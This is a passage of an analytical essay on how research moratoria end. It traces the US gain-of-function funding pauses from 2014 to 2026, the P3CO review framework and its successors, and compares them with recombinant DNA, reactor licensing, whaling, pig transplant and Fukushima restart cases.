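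Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, compared the chance of a laboratory infection with different viruses, setting seasonal flu at 1. The relative chance was 0.10 (range 0.07 to 0.15) for past pandemic flu strains and 0.03 for the SARS virus. Laboratories handle both under stricter containment than seasonal flu.

Most importantly, Casagrande concluded that a flu strain would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people who caught it. All the other combinations of traits the analysts considered carried less total risk than the flu of 1918.

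The analysts also estimated that a deliberate act that secretly infected a member of the public would match the risk from accidents if it happened only once every 50 to 200 years, so Casagrande recommended paying as much attention to security as to safety. When they assessed the risk from published information, they considered only what future papers might add, and found that little such risk remained for influenza because so much was already in print. This offers little reassurance about the original dispute, because the journals had by then published the details that NSABB tried to keep out of print in 2011.

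The assessment of benefits relied on published arguments and interviews and produced no numbers. The analysts thought some gain-of-function work offered benefits that no other method could provide, while other work had alternatives.

### Why the risks were relative

Most of the results on accident risk were ratios because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. A worker probably overfills a tube about as often whatever virus is in it, so dividing one strain's risk by another's cancels the unknown accident rate. The ratios work well for ranking experiments, but they cannot show how likely any experiment is to start a pandemic, because that depends on the accident rate.

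The analysts did try one absolute estimate, which Klotz (2015) quotes and criticizes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. They knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which studied seasonal flu. They calculated that if three infections had occurred unnoticed, the laboratories could trigger a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

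The rest of their figures for seasonal flu give a similar answer. The analysts estimated that about 2 percent of laboratory infections would start a local outbreak and that about 20 percent of those outbreaks would become a pandemic, so about 1 infection in 250 would lead to a pandemic. Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year, which makes the average wait for a pandemic about 1,700 years. The analysts had models for what happens after an infection, but the number of infections was a guess. With ten unnoticed infections instead of three, the average wait would be 500 years.

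Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought the guess was too low because people with mild flu may not notice it or may assume they caught it elsewhere, and because the analysts had left out accident records the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had compiled for other dangerous pathogens. He still used their numbers to calculate the risk from a laboratory studying bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. If the laboratory took the same precautions as a SARS laboratory, its chance of starting a pandemic was about 1.8 in 10 million per year. A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5 percent of those infected would kill about 90 million people, so the expected toll was about 16 deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a human-subjects study with that expected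 toll, and called for a ban.

This calculation is a good reply to anyone reassured by a wait of thousands of years. But its result is no more certain than the guess of three infections, and it applies the odds for seasonal flu to a virus whose spread among people nobody had observed. Klotz also thought the true figure might be 50 times higher, because a single infected worker could start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first. The estimates of absolute risk from the analysis and its critic therefore still differed widely, and neither side had the data to settle the question.

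The board's own working group described much the same weakness. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (draft of 6 May 2016) praised the analysis as thorough but found the accident results hard to interpret without a baseline. A tenfold increase may not matter if the original risk is tiny, while even a slight increase may matter if the risk is already large. The choice of comparison also mattered, because the added risk of almost any modification looks small next to the risk of the 1918 virus, which laboratories had permission to study. The group also complained that the analysts did not always make clear how reliable their data were, especially the information from interviews.

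### From the analysis to a policy

The working group used the analysis mainly to identify which gain-of-function studies were risky enough to need extra oversight. It found that only a small subset were, and defined these as studies that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. This definition closely matches the riskiest combination in Casagrande's results. The group concluded that some studies might be too dangerous to do at all, but did not say how much risk would rule a study out. It recommended that reviewers from several disciplines judge each proposal before the government funded it.

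The group also recommended that the government consider collecting the data on laboratory accidents that the analysts had lacked. In effect, it proposed to gather this evidence after the pause, under the new rules.

Much of the procedure was older than the analysis. Epstein says the board modeled its proposed review on the 2013 framework, which HHS had written without any such study. The analysts finished their draft in December 2015, and when Casagrande presented the results at the board's January 2016 meeting, the board already had draft recommendations to discuss. The working group made significant changes to that existing plan between January and May, so it did not simply ignore what it heard.

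NSABB delivered its report in May 2016. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then led work on a government-wide policy and published it on 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) made the exit condition much more precise but did not lift the pause itself. An agency that adopts a review process consistent with the guidance "will have satisfied the requirements for lifting that agency's moratorium". The guidance was not binding, so an agency could also leave its own pause in place.

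OSTP followed the board's recommendations closely, with a few changes. The board had wanted scientific evidence that a pathogen could arise naturally, but OSTP asked only that it be a "credible source" of a future human pandemic, which, as Epstein notes, allows for pandemics that do not begin in nature. OSTP also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production from the extra review, whereas the board had listed them as examples of work that would usually not need it.

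### The P3CO framework

HHS took another eleven months to adopt its own process. Its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* came out on 19 December 2017. It is known as the P3CO framework, after the White House's name for the policy, "Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight".

A proposal needs the extra review if the funding agency can reasonably anticipate that the work will create, transfer or use an *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen*. This is a pathogen that someone has made more transmissible or virulent, and that is now likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Because the test is the expected result, the starting material need not be dangerous to humans. Pathogens found in nature do not count, however deadly they are.

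Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that any review done beforehand has to rely on expectations, and that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have started. Unlike the 2013 framework and the funding pause, the definition also covers viruses nobody has thought to list, but someone has to judge what to expect from an experiment.

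The reviewers apply eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly if something goes wrong.
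6. They will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows for managing risk and for continuing oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Suppose a university virologist asked NIH in 2018 to fund work that might allow an animal virus to spread among people. Scientific reviewers would score the proposal on merit alone, but could note that it might involve an enhanced pathogen. If NIH was interested in funding it, its staff would decide whether it met the definition and, if it did, would have to send it to HHS. A group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health would examine the risks, the benefits and the plan for reducing the risks. It could recommend funding the work, refusing it, or funding it with changed experiments or extra safeguards. NIH would then make the decision and report it to HHS and OSTP.

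NIH therefore controlled which proposals the reviewers saw, and by Epstein's count they saw only four in seven years. Epstein also worries that a strong score on one criterion could make up for a weak score on another, because OSTP had written that projects should satisfy all the criteria, whereas HHS wrote that reviewers would "consider" them. But HHS also directed reviewers to recommend against any research "not in accordance with all of the criteria", so the stricter reading seems better. The third criterion is the least definite. It requires someone to compare risks with benefits, which a thousand-page analysis had failed to do, for a single project and without any numerical threshold.

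The framework allows HHS and OSTP, after consulting other departments, to release a pathogen from the special review if new information about its risks or benefits shows that the review is no longer appropriate. This is an exit condition based on evidence, but it applies only to ending the review of a particular pathogen.

### What ended the funding pause

On the day the framework appeared, NIH removed the funding pause, but proposals that fell under the framework still had to go through the new review before NIH could fund them. In NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), it gave the framework as the reason. HHS likewise stated that adopting the framework lifted the pause on its own research. Neither agency cited a finding that the risk was small. The risk analysis becomes harder to find with each step toward the decision to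 resume:

| Document | Use of the risk analysis |
|---|---|
| NSABB working group's draft, May 2016 | Reviews its strengths and limits at length, and draws on it to separate the riskiest studies from the rest |
| OSTP guidance, January 2017 | Follows the board's recommendations without mentioning the analysis |
| P3CO framework, December 2017 | Adopts OSTP's definitions and nearly all its wording, also without mentioning the analysis |
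| NIH notice, December 2017 | Mentions a process to assess risks and benefits, but no result |

By the end of the pause, officials had a better idea of which experiments were riskiest, which is limited new safety evidence. They still did not know how often laboratory staff get infected with these viruses, or whether the strains that had started the dispute could cause a pandemic. Casagrande had told the board that nobody could predict how a virus would spread among people from how it spread among ferrets, and that nobody knew whether the transmissibility already seen in ferrets was enough to make a strain dangerous.

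The dates make it easier than in the earlier cases to check whether findings alone would have ended the pause. The analysts' findings were public from December 2015, but the pause continued for two more years, until HHS had a procedure. Other departments had the same findings but never adopted a procedure, and Epstein reports that the pause stayed in force for them. This is weaker evidence, because those departments may not have wanted to fund such work anyway. Still, both the delay at HHS and the continued pause elsewhere suggest that findings without a procedure would not have ended the pause.

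The pause ended with an agreed review procedure, as the officials who imposed it had said it would. The procedure probably would have been enough without the risk findings. HHS had approved a similar review process in 2013 without a risk analysis. The 2014 announcement required the government to evaluate the risks, but a much shorter study would have met that requirement. The analysis could still have changed the outcome, because a sufficiently alarming result might have led to a ban on some experiments.

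Studying the hazard explains only part of the long delay. The board's report came about 19 months after the pause began, and the White House and HHS then took about another 19 months to write the rules.

The pause might have lasted even longer if the government had instead adopted the Cambridge Working Group's condition. The NSABB working group wrote that the accident assessment was not fully quantitative. Supporters of the research could have replied that it was as quantitative as the data allowed, and the condition gave nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

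In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a loophole in the fourth criterion. He said a proposal to test whether one specific natural strain could easily become transmissible between ferrets will always pass it, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. Osterholm still worried, as he had in 2013, about the publication of dangerous details.

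Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, would have liked to see the framework work as intended before the pause ended. This was reasonable. NIH kept accepting applications throughout the pause, so HHS could have put several of them through the new review, published how the reviewers reached their decisions, and released the money only after outsiders had examined the results. That would have shown whether NIH referred the right proposals and whether the reviewers were willing to refuse one, though not how likely a pandemic was.

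## Gain-of-function research since 2017: a settlement that did not hold

After the funding pause, the P3CO reviewers were willing to refuse proposals. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency, lists four projects. Two dated from 2013 and were about how bird flu viruses spread through the air or among mammals. During the 2014 pause, their funds went to other research within the same awards. NIH referred both to the review group in 2018. The group approved them with changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and NIH funded them in 2019. In the other two cases, referred in 2019 and 2024, the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the project referred in 2019 and none of the one referred in 2024.

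The official record shows that the panel rejected the risky part of two of the four projects it reviewed and changed the other two. This contradicts Britschgi's (2025) claim, in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, that the panel let almost everything proceed without modification.

The weakness was that few proposals reached review. Epstein compares the four referrals with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or had a much broader category in mind. But even if only one in ten was right, that would leave about six correct reports, compared with fewer than one review a year. Epstein thinks either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most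 of this research was escaping review, and finds neither reassuring.

The best-known project that the reviewers never saw was at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. With NIH money, researchers there put spike proteins from various bat coronaviruses onto another bat virus and tested the hybrids in mice engineered to carry the human receptor. NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not cover the original grant and that P3CO did not cover its renewal, but it added a condition that work must stop if a hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified virus. Epstein considers the decision within NIH's rights because the definition called for subjective judgment. That is fair, but the same subjectivity gave the agency funding the work wide discretion over whether anyone else would review it.

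### The 2023 reviews and the 2024 policy

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (January 2023). It found that HHS had never given funding agencies a standard for what they could "reasonably anticipate" an experiment would produce. Agencies could therefore interpret the test inconsistently, and HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO also recommended that HHS tell the public who took part in the reviews, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and it had still not carried them out by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

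In March 2023, NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, raised a different objection, that P3CO applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. COVID-19 had shown how much damage a virus of modest virulence could do, so the board recommended covering moderately transmissible and moderately virulent pathogens as well. It also recommended ending the exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine work.

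OSTP, the White House science office, published a new policy on 6 May 2024, to take effect a year later. Congress had by then authorized it to set binding rules for all federally funded work of this kind, a power it lacked in 2017. The policy extended to pathogens that would cause "moderate to severe" disease and dropped both exemptions. It also defined "reasonably anticipated" as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which partly addressed GAO's first criticism. Funding agencies still chose which proposals to send for higher review. Lipsitch, of the Cambridge Working Group, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

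Epstein's main objection is that OSTP dropped the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls the requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it stopped researchers from building a dangerous pathogen they had dreamed up. Dropping it might have had no effect, since the benefits still had to justify the risks, but a researcher could now argue that the basic knowledge might one day prove invaluable, and that argument can justify almost any risk. The requirement was also one of the easier ones to apply. Virologists can use evidence to debate whether a virus might plausibly arise, whereas nobody had found a reliable way to weigh an experiment's risks against its benefits.

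### The 2025 order

The 2024 policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to, the White House issued Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. OSTP also had to issue guidance for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and for suspending federally funded research of this kind in the United States at least until the revision was complete. So the new pause, like the one in 2014, was to last until the government had written a policy.

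NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later. It said in June that it would suspend existing projects and announced in July that it had suspended 40. Britschgi reports that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list, because it included bacterial and fungal projects that posed little risk to the public and almost no virology. Richard Ebright, who had called the order a "major step", accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying it by not reporting the dangerous projects in their own portfolios. The order's broad definition could also explain some of the odd choices, but not why the list had so few virus projects.

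The deadline of 2 September 2025 passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for missing it. By Nickels's account, the arguments inside NIH were mostly about how much the public would see and whether the government could grant waivers, for reasons such as national security. Nobody was waiting for a study of the hazard. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

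### How the 2026 policy sorts research

The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order, and the government released it on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) abandons P3CO's focus on human pandemics and applies to any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Its central test is whether an experiment could produce any of seven outcomes:

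1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a host population more susceptible
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

| Category | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | The work seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
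| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | The work "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it |
| Other life sciences research | Neither description fits | Allowed, but researchers must attest to their assessment in writing and keep checking |

Separate provisions restrict research abroad, whatever its subject.

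For example, the government could not fund a project that would create mutations in a bird flu virus to find out which ones let it spread between ferrets, because that work seeks one of the listed outcomes. The two bird flu projects that HHS approved after 2018 would probably be ineligible for funding today.

Now suppose the virologist wants to grow the virus with an antibody to test how well the antibody works. The virus might evolve resistance. If that is a "substantial risk", the experiment is prohibited, but if it is only a potential result, the experiment can go to review. Under the policy, which uses the wording of the 2024 definition, an outcome is potential when experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. The policy doesn't define how likely an outcome must be for the risk to count as substantial.

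If the experiment goes to review, the virologist and a university committee write a full assessment of its risks and benefits and a plan for changing it so that it stays out of the prohibited category. The review body has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency then decides. The review body's main job is supposed to be making sure that nobody creates an enhanced pathogen, whereas the P3CO group asked whether the benefits justified creating one. However, according to a footnote, a contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm.

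The policy does address the shortage of referrals. Funding agencies must look for dangerous projects that researchers have failed to identify, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raises no concern. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years if such statements are deliberately false. If the review body uses the audits, it should eventually be able to tell whether only four projects reached P3CO review because few needed it.

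### Still suspended in December 2026

The policy keeps the suspension of potentially dangerous work in place until agencies have issued guidance on carrying out the policy and the review mechanisms exist, which is another procedural exit condition. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the suspension will then be lifted and that the projects NIH flagged can go through the new process. For work in the prohibited category, the pause has become a ban with no exit condition, although OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years.

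The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but a later section gives them 120. The later section also gives them 90 days to set up the review body. NIH uses the 120-day deadline for the guidance. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release date, which makes the review body due on 26 October and the guidance on 25 November. Counting from 20 July makes each due eight days earlier. Only the 180-day deadline falls in January 2027.

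In early December 2026, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming, and there was no public sign of it or of the review body. The suspension therefore appears to still be in force, 19 months after the order. A condition that requires only paperwork can evidently take a long time to meet, as it did after 2014.

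The delay affects some research that has little to do with pandemics. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says the 40 projects remain paused and about half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Other paused projects study antibodies without working directly with a pathogen.

### What supporters and researchers think of it

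NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, is the policy's most prominent supporter. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he welcomes the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and the independent assessment of other risky projects. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that the policy will replace several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one, and that a public-facing review body will help restore trust.

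Researchers dispute that the policy is clear. The American Society for Microbiology calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and warns that broad definitions and heavy penalties will hold back work the country needs against infectious disease (ASM, 2026). Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the ways officials could carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy was meant to discourage all research related to infectious diseases.

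The complaint about ambiguity is justified, because the antibody example depends on an undefined word and a researcher who guesses wrong could lose years of funding. Gronvall's claim about intent is harder to support, since the policy expressly permits developing medical countermeasures. But cautious universities could produce much the same effect without anyone intending it.

In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. Under P3CO, one gap was that NIH itself decided which of its projects needed outside review. That is a good reason for an independent body and audits, but a weaker reason for a ban, because the P3CO reviewers had shown they would reject dangerous work that reached them.

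### Why recombinant DNA went differently

The recombinant DNA guidelines have lasted much longer, at nearly 50 years, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards. According to NIH's comparison (2026), the new rules would extend to unmodified microbes that cause human disease and would keep the local biosafety committees. The proposal revises working rules, however, and research continues while NIH considers comments. The government has never reimposed a general halt on recombinant DNA work.

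One possible explanation is that researchers tested the hazards of recombinant DNA after work resumed, most directly in the polyoma experiments, but did much less testing for enhanced pathogens. A GAO search for literature from 2019 to 2024 on the risks and benefits of this research found 11 relevant sources, including seven commentaries and only two research articles. GAO also consulted a 2016 report because it summarized the risk analysis done during the funding pause. By December 2025, nobody had acted on GAO's older recommendation that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories. The settlement also produced little experience, since HHS approved only two projects under P3CO, whereas biologists had made millions of recombinant clones by 1983. This helps explain why P3CO's defenders had so little evidence to cite. It doesn't explain why the government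 acted in 2025, and better evidence might have been alarming.

The evidence more directly supports blaming P3CO's narrow scope. The survey, NSABB's report and the Wuhan grant all suggest that the framework missed research that many people expected it to cover. NIH started in 1976 with strict rules for a wide range of experiments and loosened them as it learned more, whereas HHS started with a narrow definition that both later policies widened. Researchers have a reason to support rules that loosen over time, while every project that a narrow rule misses gives critics a reason to reopen it. The lack of control over privately funded work can't explain the difference, because the 1976 guidelines had the same gap.

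Distrust of NIH is also a plausible cause, but Erwin Chargaff accused the agency of a conflict of interest in the 1970s and its recombinant DNA guidelines survived. NIH began amending those guidelines in public in 1979, which let outsiders see more of the process. HHS was much less open about P3CO, and in 2026 GAO was still asking it to publish more about how it reviews risk. Secrecy may therefore have damaged the settlement more than having a funding department run the review.

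The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 best explains the timing. Epstein, writing in 2025, finds no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or an animal market origin, but says the argument over Wuhan revived interest in the rules. Britschgi notes that Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had both asserted that gain-of-function research created the virus. Officials who believe that are likely to want a ban. Nobody ever blamed recombinant DNA research for a comparable disaster. But some dissatisfaction predated the pandemic. In January 2020, the government asked NSABB how to balance security with openness about gain-of-function research.

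These causes probably reinforced each other. If NIH had sent the Wuhan renewal to the P3CO group, the reviewers might have approved it, but people could at least have examined a decision made outside the funding agency. Instead, at a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, had a shouting match over whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. According to Epstein, Paul used the term for research that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for research that required P3CO review.

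## How far the three cases support a general rule

The three fields supply six pauses, leaving aside the local one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Five have ended.

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | Stated exit condition | Reason given for lifting | Still unknown at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from July 1974 | None, but a meeting was due early in 1975 | 7 months | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate ways to prevent spread | Work could proceed with appropriate safeguards | Whether bacteria carrying tumor virus DNA could harm an animal |
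| New reactor licenses, from March 1979 | None at first; in December, President Carter asked for an end within six months | 11 months to the first low-power license, 17 to the first full-power one | NRC criteria for improved safety | The NRC had settled its requirements | How likely and how severe the next meltdown would be |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, from July 1979 | None | Just over 6 years | Assurance that the plant could run safely | Hearings were over and NRC staff again supported the owner's management | How often reactors in general would melt down |
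| H5N1 flu experiments, from January 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | None beyond the date | The pause had met its aims in some countries | Whether the altered viruses could spread among people |
| Gain-of-function funding, from October 2014 | Less than a year | 38 months | A deliberative process, then a new federal policy | HHS had adopted the P3CO framework | How often laboratory staff get infected, and whether the disputed strains could cause a pandemic |
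| Dangerous gain-of-function research, from May 2025 | 120 days | 19 months so far | A revised policy, and later also agency guidance and a review body | Not lifted | Much the same questions |

Four of the five completed pauses ended when the people in charge were satisfied with a set of rules. Unit 1 is a partial exception, because findings about its owner affected the restart date.

The planned lengths were poor guides to the actual ones. All three gain-of-function pauses lasted more than three times as long as planned. Reactor licensing came closest to its target. A low-power license followed Carter's request by less than three months, and a full-power license by about eight months.

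### Three famous American cases

Three cases are weak evidence that moratoria "typically" end on agreed procedures. Even if only half of all moratoria ended that way, three picked at random would all do so one time in eight. If the share were as low as 37 percent, it would still happen about one time in 20.

The three cases are also not a random sample. They are famous because they were controversial and well documented, and procedures generate records. A scare refuted within weeks produces no guidelines or hearings, and few historians study it. Pauses that ended on evidence may therefore be underrepresented among the well-known ones. Aircraft groundings would be a good place to look for them, since investigators can often find the fault and engineers can fix it.

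The cases also influenced one another. NIH was central to two of them, and scientists arguing about flu in 2014 still compared their situation with Asilomar. If later officials copied the recombinant DNA settlement, the later cases partly repeat the first and give less support for a general rule than independent cases would.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes a related bias in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). People remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control but largely overlook technologies that nobody built, so restraint looks rarer than it was. Studying only how pauses ended creates a similar bias, because the sample leaves out pauses that never ended.

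### Twelve moratoria compared

Herzog and Parson (2016) make the broadest comparison in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*. They studied twelve moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, to learn how a moratorium on climate engineering might work. They sort moratoria by purpose. Some give people time to assess and control a risk, some are partial victories for opponents who think an activity is wrong in itself, and some keep the peace while governments negotiate.

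None of the twelve ended because a study found the activity safe. Two of them came close to testing whether good news is enough.

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero and planned to reassess the decision using a 1990 report from its Scientific Committee. The report concluded that whalers could hunt some stocks sustainably under quotas. Member countries still refused to lift the moratorium until they had procedures to ensure that whalers obeyed the quotas, and the committee's chairman resigned. Talks on those procedures stalled, and the moratorium was still in place when Herzog and Parson wrote.

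In 1983, countries in a treaty on ocean dumping adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste, pending an expert assessment due in 1985. The assessment was inconclusive, so they extended the moratorium. A second panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm, though it stressed the importance of protecting the sea. The countries banned the dumping in 1993.

Whaling supports the procedural rule in one respect, because the halt stayed in force after a favorable finding when there was no agreed procedure. But it also suggests that some countries demanding a procedure did not want one to succeed. *Moratoria in international politics* (2011) concludes that the whaling moratorium was in practice a moral denunciation of killing whales, and that the European halt on approving genetically modified crops served mainly to cool a political dispute, although both were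 formally in place pending scientific evidence.

An agreed procedure may not be enough either. In 1974 Congress imposed a four-month moratorium on federally funded research on living embryos and fetuses. The government lifted it in 1975 with regulations that required an ethics board to review proposals. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so there was no one to carry out the approval procedure. In 1985 Congress turned this accidental moratorium into a legal prohibition that lasted until 1993.

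The rule seems to apply mainly when most objectors are worried about risk and would accept the activity under good enough controls. Herzog and Parson put recombinant DNA and the flu research in that group, and reactor licensing after Three Mile Island probably belongs there too. People who think an activity is wrong in itself have little reason to accept either a reassuring study or a licensing board.

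### What studies of technological restraint add

Researchers have separately studied why people hold back from technologies that look valuable, but they have written much less about what makes people start again. Maas's essay lists delays and abandoned projects, from nuclear-powered aircraft to weather weapons, and attributes them to causes that include cost, infighting, treaties and fear of the risks. In one example, investors in England neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills, a delay that could have ended as soon as somebody checked the law. Maas has also described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis.

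In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that trying to prevent people from building dangerous machines at all deserves consideration. She addresses whether to slow down but offers no general account of how pauses end.

The most relevant example, climate engineering, comes from AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which also draws on case studies of nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. For years, climate scientists informally avoided research on deliberately cooling the planet. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo, after which the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Herzog and Parson credit a 2006 article by the atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen with reopening the debate. On either account, research picked up because a prominent scientist made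 the subject respectable, not because of a new rule or a finding that the methods were safe. Informal pauses may often end this way, and they leave no record of a formal decision to lift them.

### Pig transplants, 1997 to 1998

The American hold on pig-to-human transplant trials is a harder test for the procedural rule because its exit condition was largely technical. Pigs carry a virus called porcine endogenous retrovirus, or PERV, in their DNA. In March 1997 the London virologist Robin Weiss reported that it could infect human cells in culture. On 16 October, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put all trials using pig cells, tissues or organs on hold. According to CDC's *U.S. Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation*, the companies running trials first had to develop sensitive tests for the virus in the pig material and in patients, and write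 consent forms explaining what the laboratory finding might mean.

An FDA advisory panel met on 17 December. Lisa Seachrist, covering it for the trade publication *BioWorld*, reported that about 100 patients had already received fetal pig brain tissue or treatment involving pig liver cells. Genetic tests had not found PERV in any patient's blood cells, but such tests miss some common human viruses, and there was no antibody test yet. One panel member, a Harvard microbiologist, thought it possible that every patient was infected. Another pointed out that 60,000 people were waiting for organs. The chairman said that without data they had "moved into the realm of opinion". The panel generally thought some trials could proceed while researchers studied animals and the patients already treated.

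The FDA then began lifting the hold case by case. Seachrist reported that by the time of a federal workshop in January 1998, the company Diacrin was transplanting pig nerve cells to treat Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and epilepsy. At that workshop, the surgeon Fritz Bach called for a moratorium until there was a way for the public to consent to the risk. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who had served on the recombinant DNA committee, wanted a similar national body to review transplant trials. The FDA had let trials restart without a public consent process or a national review body.

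General rules don't explain the dates of the hold. The Public Health Service published draft guidelines more than a year before it began, and the final version came out in 2001, about three years after trials resumed.

Evidence and procedure are hard to separate in this case. A virus test is most like an added safeguard, because doctors can use it to reject infected material or catch an infection early. But each use also produces evidence about the original hazard. The negative results from the first 100 patients were limited new safety evidence, and researchers could not have obtained them without the kind of tests the FDA was demanding.

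The hazard remained uncertain long after trials resumed. PBS reports that a 1999 study found no active infection in 160 patients who had received pig tissue, but that work with pig cells in mice gave new reasons for caution in late 2000 and early 2001. FDA (2022) was still asking advisers which types of PERV posed the greatest risk and how to reduce that risk.

The FDA made trials of transplants from monkeys and apes depend on scientific findings. According to BioCentury's *Xenotransplant safety* (1999), the FDA told companies not to propose such trials "until sufficient scientific information exists" about the risks. Some companies satisfied the FDA on pigs within about three months, whereas the 2022 FDA briefing still describes primates as excluded. The type of condition may explain this difference, but the cases also differed in other ways. Primate viruses worried experts more, because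 HIV closely resembles a monkey virus. Most companies also wanted to use pigs anyway, so few had a reason to seek the missing information.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, Japan's reactors shut down one at a time for routine inspections rather than under a single order. They stayed off while the national government and local leaders argued over restarts, and by 5 May 2012 none was running.

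Two reactors at Ohi restarted in July 2012 under provisional standards that ministers had drawn up in April. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda argued that the country needed the electricity. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, did not open until September 2012, and its New Regulatory Requirements took effect on 8 July 2013. The Ohi reactors shut down again in September 2013. On 11 August 2015, Sendai 1 became the first reactor to restart under the new requirements.

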